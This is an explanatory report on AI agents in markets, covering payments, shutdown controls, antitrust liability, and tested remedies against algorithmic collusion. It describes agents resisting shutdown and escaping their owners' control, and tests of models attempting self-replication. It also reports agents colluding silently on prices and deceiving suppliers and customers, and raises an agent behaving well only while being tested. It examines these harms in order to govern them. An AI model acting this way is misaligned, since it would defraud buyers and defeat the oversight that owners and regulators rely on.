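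Agents often pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the university research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), explains why agents might use them for very small payments. Web designers once planned for browsers to pay for pages a few cents at a time, but people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth it. An agent can make that decision quickly under a policy its owner sets once.

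Stablecoins also give someone other than the owner a way to stop an agent. Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent with its own wallet may therefore lose access to its money even if nobody else has the key. Currencies without an issuer, such as Bitcoin, can't be frozen this way.

### Unstoppable autonomous agents

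The IC3 survey, first published in June 2026, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down. Some might also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Allen and colleagues think such an agent could arise if someone deliberately deployed it to persist, or if an agent built for ordinary work escaped its owner's control. It could cause harm without having a harmful goal. One told only to make money would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it make more.

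The survey treats this as a threat to prepare for. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers but could not complete the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks. The tests covered earlier models, so they are poor evidence about the newest ones, but they suggest that identity checks at companies that rent out computers are useful barriers. The survey lists how to detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the power to intervene as an open research question.

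A wallet does not by itself make an agent independent. Coin Insider's *Crypto and AI Are Far From Meaningful Integration, IC3 Survey Concludes* reports that the survey classes the claim that AI wallets create autonomy as false in its strong form or unsupported. An agent still needs a computer and a model, and whoever supplies them can usually cut off its access.

At present, officials may more often meet the opposite problem, a person posing as an autonomous agent. An investigator who believes an agent was responsible may stop looking for the people who were paid. A separate IC3 paper covered more than 1,900 crypto projects and found no clear evidence that most AI-agent platforms were trading autonomously, although the platforms' tokens were worth over $3 billion in total. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that token holders lost a combined $191.7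 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains.

American rules on money transfers also leave a gap. Since 2013, the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, has regulated businesses that exchange or issue virtual currency, but not people who only use it. Checks therefore happen mostly where people convert tokens into ordinary money. An agent that earns tokens and spends them on services from other agents may never go through these checks.

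### Four ways to tie an agent to its owner

| Tie | What it provides | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A responsible person for each agent | Paperwork and fees, which weigh most on small owners | Unregistered agents and people who lend their names |
| Verified identity | Proof of which agent sent a request | New software for shops and agents, and some loss of privacy | Whether the agent is honest |
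| Transaction records | A history of what the agent bought, sold and promised | Storage, and the risk of leaking business secrets | Deals outside the recorded system, and false entries |
| A working stop control | A way to end the harm | Regular drills, and lost trade after a false alarm | Harm done before anyone notices |

Hadfield and Koh note that a firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and that AI agents have no equivalent requirement. One option is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company answerable for its actions. The register must lead to a human being. A bill introduced in the Wyoming Legislature in 2026 would make registered agents, the local representatives that companies must appoint, keep the names of all owners of each company. If two LLCs owned each other, that list would name only the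 two LLCs and no human. A better register would also name a person who has the power to stop the AI agent and has agreed to use that power.

The cost of identity checks depends on whether each copy of an agent counts as a separate agent. Suppose a check costs $5 and a firm runs 10,000 short-lived copies of a purchasing agent. Checking each copy would cost $50,000. Checking the firm once and letting it issue a credential to every copy would cost little more than $5, and an investigator could still trace any copy to the firm.

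Verified identity systems such as Web Bot Auth can't show that an agent will keep its promises. Agents advertise their skills to one another through standard descriptions called "Agent Cards", but Allen and colleagues point out that these are only claims agents make about themselves. Putting the cards on a blockchain makes those claims permanent but doesn't make them accurate. Reputation scores help only after someone has been harmed, and an owner with a bad score can start again under a new name unless the identity can be traced to a person.

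**Transaction records.** A blockchain publishes every payment, but not the emails that would reveal a false quote. The owner usually holds those emails, so an investigator should compare them with the supplier's copies. Hadfield and Koh raise the harder question of how long records should last. Permanently blacklisting an agent for one accidental breach could push all trade towards a few old agents with clean histories, but discarding records quickly lets cheats return.

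An agent's owner may never have tested its stop button. A drill should check that the agent stops placing orders, that scheduled payments stop, and that no copy keeps running elsewhere. If the agent is rented, the vendor should also be able to stop all of these when the client doesn't respond. Because a few vendors serve many clients, requiring this of vendors would cover a large part of the market at low cost, though it would not cover owners who download a model and run it themselves.

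A spending cap limits how much money an agent can waste before someone stops it. If an agent can spend $500 a day and its owner checks on it once a week, the agent can waste at most $3,500 between checks. The cap doesn't prevent harm that costs almost nothing to cause, such as sending false invoices to strangers.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) recommends the stricter safeguard of wallets that require a human signature. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, someone spends 100 minutes a day approving them and will probably stop reading them carefully. Requiring a signature only for payments above $100 saves most of that time, but the agent could split a large payment into small ones, so the owner also needs a daily limit. Both have to be in place before the money goes in, because nobody else can add them once an agent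 alone holds the key.

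## Deciding who is liable for what an agent does in a market

An owner who can stop an agent is not necessarily liable for what it did. Suppose two online shops are the sellers in the two-seller market from earlier sections, and each owner tells an agent only to maximise profit. Both agents settle at a price of $1.70, above the competitive price of $1.473. With 1,000 potential buyers a day, the higher price costs buyers about $75,600 a year and earns the two owners about $59,500 more between them. The owners have never spoken and the agents have exchanged no messages, so the owners probably owe the buyers nothing under US and EU competition law.

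### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, so the buyers have to show that the shops had an agreement. If they could show that, federal law would let them recover three times what they overpaid, which is about $216,000 for each year, and collect all of it from either shop.

EU law is a little wider, because Article 101 of the EU treaty bans both agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But the EU's Court of Justice has accepted since the 1970s that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, which is what two agents are doing when they respond to each other's public prices.

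This gap in the law exists partly because a ban would be hard to obey. A shopkeeper who knows the price across the street can't forget it, and a court that ordered the shopkeeper to ignore it would soon be setting prices itself. A second reason is that people rarely manage to keep prices high without talking to each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents remove this second reason, since they can coordinate silently and leave no evidence of a conspiracy. The position paper therefore proposes that the law treat the use of such agents as implying an intention to collude, unless tests of their behaviour show otherwise.

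That presumption goes too far, because the same language model can price competitively or collusively depending on how it is deployed. But agents also weaken the first reason, because a court can order an owner to withhold a rival's price from an agent but can't make a manager forget it.

Some laws already apply to firms that act alone. The FTC can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, and its claim about Amazon's Nessie program relies on this power. EU law bans the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold jointly, but an authority would have to show that the two shops dominate their market and that $1.70 is unfairly high.

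### Agents that email each other

Suppose one agent writes "let's both charge $1.70" and another accepts. This is price-fixing, which US courts treat as illegal *per se*, meaning buyers don't have to prove it harmed competition. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and examine the effect on the market.

The owners are unlikely to protect their companies from civil claims by objecting that they never agreed to anything. Most American states have a statute under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's direction, and hold the firm liable for the algorithm's prices.

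Criminal liability depends more on what people knew. Daniel Glad, then the acting head of criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in May 2026 that "the model did it" is "not compliance". He places intent in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. An owner who finds the emails and leaves the agent running is therefore at serious risk of criminal liability, and so is one who deployed it to make such deals. Prosecutors would have a harder case against an owner who never looked at the emails.

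Glad also warned that the department charges individuals, and that legal advice is no defence. But he said he was not announcing a charging theory, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI-Powered Pricing Tools* points out that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution involving such algorithms ended in a guilty plea, and the sellers in that case had themselves agreed to fix prices.

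### Firms that share a vendor

If the two shops rent their agents from the same vendor, the best guide is a court decision about Las Vegas hotels. Hotel guests sued several casino-hotels that had licensed GuestRev, a pricing program, from Cendyn. The program recommended room prices at least daily, and Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations.

The guests lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, wrote that competitors do not break Section 1 by independently buying the same software, even if they know their rivals use it and prices then rise. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want. The hotels all learn the same thing, but each still has a reason to undercut the others.

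The hotels adopted the software at different times over about a decade, which makes a secret agreement to adopt it less plausible. The guests had also dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow its recommendations. Such an agreement would have been illegal even though each hotel could override the software.

The decision leaves open two questions that matter for AI agents. Bea noted that the analysis might change if a vendor shared clients' confidential information, which the guests had not alleged. He also declined to decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. GuestRev's clients could reject the prices it recommended, but a rented agent may set prices without anyone's approval.

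The comparison with a research firm is also limited, because a vendor's program that maximised its clients' combined profit would remove their reason to undercut one another, even if each client had bought it independently. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, objected that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, according to *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*. In December 2025, the full court refused to rehear the case. Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026.

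Other courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. EDRM's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026) reports that courts were divided through 2025 over what counts as an agreement in these cases and whether the *per se* rule applies, and that several early rulings favored defendants. According to the Justice Department, as quoted in Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the rule can cover competitors' joint use of a pricing algorithm even if they don't always use it the same way.

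### Vendors that pool clients' data

The firms face more legal risk if the vendor uses each shop's private sales records to advise the other. The Justice Department accused RealPage, a rental software company, of doing this with landlords' data, and also alleged that the software limited rent cuts. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

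The terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) show in detail what the government objects to:

- RealPage may not use other landlords' private data when calculating a rent, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own.
- It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases.
- Those models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
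- A limit on daily price changes must apply equally to rises and cuts.
- The software may accept its own recommendations automatically only within limits that each client has set.
- RealPage may not reward clients for accepting its prices or make it harder to reject them.

A court-appointed monitor checks RealPage's compliance with the settlement. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the federal government, so the settlement binds RealPage but sets no precedent for other vendors.

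Renters received money from settlements of their class action, which a Tennessee federal court approved in a filing dated 15 October, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling companies denied wrongdoing. Landlords that used the software have also paid, including LivCor, which settled with nine states for $7 million, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports. A firm that rents an agent therefore can't assume that only the vendor will pay.

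A language model could pool data less visibly. Glad pointed out that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. If competing firms know this and enter confidential prices into the same model, it could become the hub of a conspiracy. Business contracts often rule out such training, so an investigator should check which terms each firm accepted.

### California's AB 325

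California's AB 325 changed the state's competition law from 1 January 2026. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the statute defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. If both shops rent the same agent and it watches rivals' prices, the agent probably fits this definition.

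Under the California Legislature's *AB 325*, using or distributing the algorithm is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting its recommendations. The coercion rule does not require an agreement between competitors, so a vendor that punished clients for overriding its agent could break that rule. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

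The largest change may be that buyers in California now only need to allege enough at the start of a lawsuit to make a conspiracy plausible. Federal courts generally require facts that tend to rule out independent action. Buyers whose case survives this stage can demand internal documents, which for an agent would include its prompts, messages and logs. A companion law, SB 763, raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and adds civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

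New York has a narrower statute that covers only residential rents. Neither state has outlawed the conduct in the original example. Buyers in California might get the two shops' logs more easily, but they would still lose if the logs showed only two agents responding to public prices.

### Market manipulation with and without intent

Manipulation law does not usually require an agreement, but it often requires a guilty purpose. In the earlier round-trip example, two trading agents bought a $100 stock, attracted trend followers and sold to them for a profit of $6,000. To prove that this violated section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act, the government would have to show that someone traded to induce others to buy or sell. Rule 10b-5, the main US anti-fraud rule for securities, requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness.

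An owner who wrote only "maximise profit" can deny any such purpose. The agent's forecasts may show that it expected to attract buyers. Eugene Soltes, who studied misconduct by vending-machine agents, told the Harvard Gazette that reasoning logs can sometimes resemble *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" of criminal law. But these laws concern a person's state of mind, and no established rule transfers an agent's "purpose" to its owner. Recklessness is easier to prove if the owner saw repeated warnings about the same trading pattern and did nothing.

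The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. It covers trades that give misleading signals or are likely to hold a price at an artificial level, and a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. The trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason for the trade and that it followed an accepted market practice. Criminal punishment under the related EU directive still requires intent.

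An effects rule suits agents better because it does not require proof of intent. But large legitimate orders also move prices, so an owner needs the kind of records described earlier to show why the agent traded.

A rule that requires safeguards avoids both problems. US brokers with direct access to exchanges, for example, must have safeguards against faulty orders. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards, without having to show that anyone meant to move prices.

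### Deceived customers and suppliers

A customer who is owed a refund has a simpler case. The shop made the sale, so it has to honour its terms whether its agent invented a policy, misread the complaint or never opened it. The agent's reasons matter more for punishment. A deliberate lie can justify a fraud charge or extra damages. Ignoring complaints to save tokens looks more like negligence, at least until the owner learns about it and lets it continue.

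In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded damages of about C$650. Similarly, the FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead consumers without proving that the seller meant to deceive them.

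Suppliers get less help because consumer law mostly doesn't cover them. A supplier deceived by an invented quote can sue for fraud, but usually has to show that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. It may also be able to cancel the contract, even if the misstatement was innocent. But a lie like the one about soda prices costs a supplier only a few hundred dollars, and few businesses would hire a lawyer over that. An agent could tell the same lie to hundreds of suppliers without being sued by any of them, so an authority that can combine small losses matters more than a stricter definition of fraud.

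### Who can prevent the harm and who can pay

When the law leaves room for choice, a common principle in the economics of liability is to make the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it. This works only if that party has enough money to cover the harm.

| Candidate | What it can do cheaply | Ability to pay | When it is the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Change the prompt, limit spending, read the logs | From a few hundred dollars to billions | The fault was in the model or software and hard to detect |
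| Supervising manager | Notice odd behaviour and stop the agent | Small, but can lose a job or go to prison | Nobody could have checked so many decisions |
| Software vendor | Fix a default for every client, see many clients' prices together | Usually more than a small client | The client's own instructions caused the harm |
| Model developer | Train the model to refuse fraud, publish test results | Often the largest | The harm depended on facts about one market |

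Suppose a vendor with 1,000 clients has a default setting that makes agents stop undercutting rivals. The vendor could find and fix the fault for $100,000. Testing for it would cost each client $2,000, or $2 million in total, and many wouldn't bother. But if one client's agent lies to suppliers because of a crude prompt, the client can add a ban in five minutes, and the vendor may never see the prompt.

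The agent's owner is the best starting point for liability because it chooses the goal and keeps the profit. The owner should be able to recover money from the vendor when a default setting or pooled data caused the harm. The case against a developer is strongest when its own tests showed the misconduct and it did not warn anyone. Making developers liable for all harm would be a mistake because they would have to charge careful owners for the harm careless ones cause.

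Product liability law won't compensate overcharged buyers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from high prices.

### An owner with too little to lose

Liability deters an owner only up to the value of what the owner has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For a harm that happens with a given probability,

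owner's expected cost = probability × the smaller of the harm and the owner's assets

Suppose an owner has put $10,000 into a company whose agent has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, but the owner can lose only the $10,000, so the owner's expected cost is $500. If the agent is expected to earn $5,000, the owner has an expected gain of $4,500 while society has an expected net loss of $45,000. The owner would also refuse to spend $1,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk completely, because it would save the owner only $500 on average.

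**Strict liability** makes the owner pay for any harm the agent causes, however careful the owner was. A rich company then has to count the whole $50,000 and may decide that the agent isn't worth using. Strict liability has little effect on the owner with $10,000, for whom a negligence rule, under which careful owners pay nothing, can work better. If a $400 safeguard would halve the risk, it isn't worth buying under strict liability, because it reduces the owner's expected cost only from $500 to $250. Under negligence, it is worth buying because it removes the full $500. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what reasonable care is, and there is no settled standard for AI agents.

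**Minimum capital** makes the owner put more money at risk, and **compulsory insurance** makes it pay a premium in advance:

| Rule | What the owner weighs against its profit |
|---|---|
| Liability alone, with $10,000 of assets | $500 |
| Minimum capital of $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Minimum capital of $1 million | $50,000 |
| Insurance covering $1 million, if the insurer adds 20% for its costs | A premium of $60,000 |

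A capital requirement is simple to check, but it keeps out small owners, even careful ones. Few people who want to run one vending machine have $1 million to set aside. The requirement should therefore depend on how much harm the agent could do. An owner whose agent can spend only $500 a day and cannot email strangers should have to set aside much less.

Insurance lets small owners take part in the market and can reward precautions. If a tested stop switch cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, the premium falls from $60,000 to $6,000. But the insurer must be able to check the switch and estimate the risk, and it has few past claims to base that estimate on. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so they may not pay for a cartel or a fraud.

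Shared models are a further problem for insurers. If 10,000 owners buy this cover at $60,000 each and their agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about 500 claims costing $500 million, which its $600 million in premiums should cover. If the agents all run on one model and would all fail together, the insurer faces a 5% chance of 10,000 claims costing $10 billion. It would have to limit how many clients use the same model or find someone else to cover the extreme case.

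None of these rules makes the two shops in the first example pay. An owner needs insurance or capital only against losses it is legally liable for, and owners mostly aren't liable for losses caused by silent price coordination.

### Whether supervision removes the gain from autonomy

Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible, on the assumption that they will supervise it. He also raises the main objection, that much of the promised efficiency is lost if a person has to be involved in every decision.

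Checking every decision an agent makes can take more time than the agent saves. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and saves 40 hours of work. If a manager spends three minutes checking each decision, supervision takes 50 hours, and the firm would do better without the agent.

But a manager can be liable for every decision without approving each one, just as restaurant owners are liable for food poisoning without tasting each meal. The manager could spend two and a half hours checking only the 50 riskiest decisions, such as large payments and replies to complaints. Software could compare every quoted price with the firm's records. If the company is liable too, it has a reason to pay for these checks instead of leaving the manager to take the blame for a system that nobody could watch.

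Some of the apparent gain from autonomy may come at other people's expense. If an agent saves its owner $2,000 a week in wages but costs customers $3,000 a week through unpaid refunds and false quotes, the overall result is a loss of $1,000 a week. Making the owner pay for the harm therefore doesn't sacrifice any overall gain.

These replies are weaker for pricing. A manager who looks at one price of $1.70 sees nothing wrong with it, and a program that compares it with the firm's costs would not flag it. The harm shows up only over many rounds, so the owner would have to run the pricing tests described earlier to detect it. Under present law, an owner whose agent keeps prices high without any agreement has little reason to pay for those tests.

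## Choosing measures and checking that they work

The owners of the two shops that charge $1.70 earn more at that price and probably don't have to compensate anyone for it, so the remedy has to come from someone else. A vendor, a platform or an authority can try to change the agents' instructions, the model, the way owners deploy it, or the rules of the market. Changing an instruction takes a minute, but the owner can change it back as quickly. A market rule takes longer to introduce, but it also binds owners who would rather keep the profit.

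### Written prohibitions

The easiest measure to apply is a prompt instruction forbidding collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested one in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products, and prices fall as output rises. Each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each condition. Each run received a grade from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had divided the products between them compared with the competitive outcome. The average grade was 3.10 without a prohibition and 3.02 with one. The share of severe cases fell only from 50% to 44%. Grok-4 Fast's average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

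Prohibitions have done better in some pricing tests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that two GPT-5.4 sellers charged 1.554 on average when told to maximise profit, and 1.474 when also told to avoid collusion, almost exactly the competitive price of 1.473. But the same wording had raised prices with a small DeepSeek model.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a milder warning by telling two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that someone was monitoring the market. With the more profit-focused of Fish and colleagues' two prompts, the warning lowered the average price from 1.730 to 1.582, removing more than half of the overcharge. A prohibition is easy to add, so it is worth including, but nobody can rely on it without testing it on the model in use.

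### Training the model

A vendor can instead train a model to behave well in markets, which is harder for an owner to undo than a prompt. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests such training in two simulated markets, one prone to price wars and the other to fraud.

In the first, five firms sell the same good for a year. Each pays $1 a unit for stock and $2 a day in overheads, and each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, because they undercut one another until their prices were below cost. The survivors then raised their prices to about three and a half times cost. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

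In the second market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and one fraudster secretly runs several of the sellers. The fraudster describes poor cars as good ones. When a fake seller's rating falls below 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a new identity that starts at 0.8. Fake sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10–17% when there were nine.

Karten and colleagues first tried better prompts. Prompting buyers to check each car's price and description against the seller's rating cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30% when there were six of them. Prompting firms to hold their prices above cost prevented most bankruptcies when each customer saw only one firm. But when customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the prompt.

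They then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for good results in these markets. In the price-war market, firms' survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and untrained rivals benefited too. Detection of fake sellers rose only from 88% to 92%. The price-war training took about a day on one processor, so the computing required is not much of an obstacle.

To compare models, they used an "Economic Alignment Score":

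score = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + s + g]

Here b is the bankruptcy rate, v is price volatility, d is the share of fake sellers detected, f is the share of purchases that are deceptive, s is the market survival rate and g is the agents' profit. Training raised the small model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38.

The score doesn't measure what customers pay, which is a serious gap. The trained firms settled at about $2. Five firms shared roughly 30 customers a day, so each sold about six units. Overheads therefore added 33 cents a unit, which made the break-even price $1.33. Customers were paying 50% more than the firms needed to survive. That is still better than paying a lone survivor $3.42, but an official who relied on the score could approve a model that is good at keeping prices up.

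Training can also target an agent's preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on solved examples from simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version pursues its own gain, while the other also takes into account what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

The models then set prices in a market with two sellers. With a prompt that hinted at collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

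The moral version's low prices are puzzling, because two sellers who ask "what if we both did this?" have a good reason to choose the monopoly price, which is the best outcome for both. Perhaps the model's reasoning included buyers in "everyone", or perhaps the training just made it generous. Its behaviour in a new market is hard to predict until someone finds out which.

### Changing what the agent sees

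Owners can also limit the information their agents receive. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, hiding rivals' prices and summarising past results helped bring prices close to cost.

Keeping the information hidden is difficult. An agent with a browser can look up any price that customers can see, and an owner who notices profits falling can restore the old settings. A platform could stop sending live competitor prices to sellers' software, but that would also slow down honest sellers who want to undercut a rival.

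### Certifying agents before they trade

Certification would require an agent to pass a test before it makes market decisions. The position paper on certification doesn't offer a finished test but sets out what one would need:

- The test should stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train models to pass it.
- It should judge agents by their prices and profits, not by their stated reasoning.
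- It should pit each agent against copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate should cover one prompt template, and extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity should void it.

Prices need checking as well as profits, as in Lee's all-GPT market. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of several models to make them compete. One of them, Qwen3-14B, would have passed a test based on profits alone, because its profit-gain index ended at almost exactly zero, but its average price was 1.569, well above the competitive 1.473.

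A certificate may no longer hold once the prompt changes. In Garra's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 charged 1.730 with one of Fish and colleagues' prompts and 1.398 with the other, so it could pass with the second prompt and fail badly with the first. Voiding the certificate after any change deals with this, but a shop that edits its prompt every week would need 52 certificates a year.

New rivals are harder to deal with, because the certificate holder doesn't control them. Lee's experiments showed how much the outcome can depend on which vendors' models share a market. A shop could keep its agent as certified and still end up in a collusive market because a competitor switched vendors.

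An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only under test conditions. The position paper suggests examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. This requires access to the model itself, which the developers of closed models would have to grant.

Certification is therefore most useful as a condition for deploying an agent. Requiring vendors to certify their default settings would spare small owners the cost. The certificate should lapse when the model changes, and someone still has to monitor the prices that certified agents charge.

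### Penalties that follow automatically

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested an enforced prohibition. They published a "governance graph", which lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. A simple program checks each firm's output for signs of collusion, and a second program applies only the sanctions listed in the graph. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. Every round, each firm sees its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

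The average grade fell from 3.10 without rules to 1.82, and severe cases fell from 50% to 5.6%. All six pairings improved. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions.

The logic is that a sanction deters collusion if

chance of the sanction × its size ≥ extra profit from colluding

In this market, each firm earns about $1,444 a round under competition. If each takes over one product and charges the monopoly price, it earns $1,800, or $356 more. A 35% fine takes $630 of that, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine in each round is at least 56%. A 100% fine deters collusion if the chance is at least 20%.

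The results don't show that customers paid less. The program mainly checks for specialisation and concentration, the grade measures the same two things, and firms receive notices to diversify. In the earlier study that this experiment builds on, firms often made about 80 units of the product they could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. Both products would then sell for $57.50, compared with $63.33 under competition, yet the run would receive the worst grade. Fines for specialising could also move production to the firm with higher costs. An authority copying this system should base its sanctions on prices as well.

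Garra did that with a penalty modelled on damages. Each round, a program estimates the chance of detection, which rises with the market price. It multiplies this chance by each seller's accumulated overcharge and deducts the result from that seller's profit. The agents aren't given the formula, only the reduced profit. Garra cites Joseph Harrington's theoretical model of cartels, in which damages of this kind lower the long-run price but fixed fines do not. A fixed fine is the same whether a cartel overcharges by 10 cents or 40, so it gives the cartel no reason to choose the smaller overcharge.

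| Measure | Average price, profit-focused prompt | Average price, prompt that mentions lower prices | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 |

Each average comes from only seven runs, so small differences mean little. But the damages removed most of the overcharge, even though they took only 4.7% of profit-focused sellers' earnings near the end of the runs.

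Fines of a similar size had much less effect in the position paper's experiments, where another language model acted as a warden and set fines at its own discretion. The fines took about 4% of profit, and the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. Agents may learn more from a penalty that reliably grows with the overcharge. The comparison is rough, though, because the models differed and the damages were probably larger earlier on, when prices were higher.

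In a real market, the enforcer would first have to know the competitive price, so this measure suits markets where an authority can check sellers' costs against invoices or wholesale prices.

### Adding a rival or rewarding price cuts

In the last row of Garra's table, a third seller that picks random prices around 1.47 pushed the other two sellers' prices below the new market's competitive price of about 1.38, even though it wasn't trying to undercut them. Buyers gain at first, but if sellers can't cover their costs at those prices, some will leave, and the result could resemble the price wars in *Agent Bazaar*. Adding a real competitor also costs far more than adding a simulated one, because somebody has to supply the goods.

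A platform can instead make undercutting more profitable for its existing sellers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller to more customers when it cuts its price.

Suppose the platform in the two-seller market shows customers only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal. A seller that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.69 then has every customer to itself and earns 0.535 instead of 0.304, an increase of 76%. Without the rule, the best price cut raises its earnings by 6%.

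Patient sellers could still keep the price high, because a price war under this rule would reduce both sellers' profits to almost nothing. By the earlier calculation, the high price can last if δ, the weight on the next round's profit, is above (0.535 − 0.304)/0.535 = 0.43. The rule raises this threshold from 0.17, but both figures are well below the 0.95 used in the experiments.

Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learning sellers suggest that the platform may have to take past prices into account. For example, it could keep favouring the seller that cut its price first, even after a rival matches the cut, so that the rival wins back fewer customers by retaliating.

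The rule disadvantages customers who prefer the hidden shop. While only one shop is displayed, customers are worse off than when both shops charged 1.70, unless the displayed price is below about 1.53.

### Auctions and barriers around agent markets

Some proposals would redesign the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget in a special currency. The agents could bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data.

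Suppose 200 households each receive 100 credits a month, and their agents use these to bid for 50 evening delivery slots. Since all households get the same number of credits, a rich one can't outbid a poor one just by being rich. A household that badly needs an evening delivery can spend most of its credits on one, while another saves them for something else. The outcome counts as fair if no household would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to its own.

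Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better even with equal budgets, and that people without an agent would need some other way to take part. The auction also needs proof that each account belongs to a different person, because a fraudster with nine accounts would receive nine budgets.

The special currency could also partly separate agent markets from the human economy. For instance, if agents can convert at most $1 million a day into dollars, they can withdraw no more than that each day during a crash, before supervisors respond. But a limit gives agents a reason to convert early, before others use up the day's allowance, much as the prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling.

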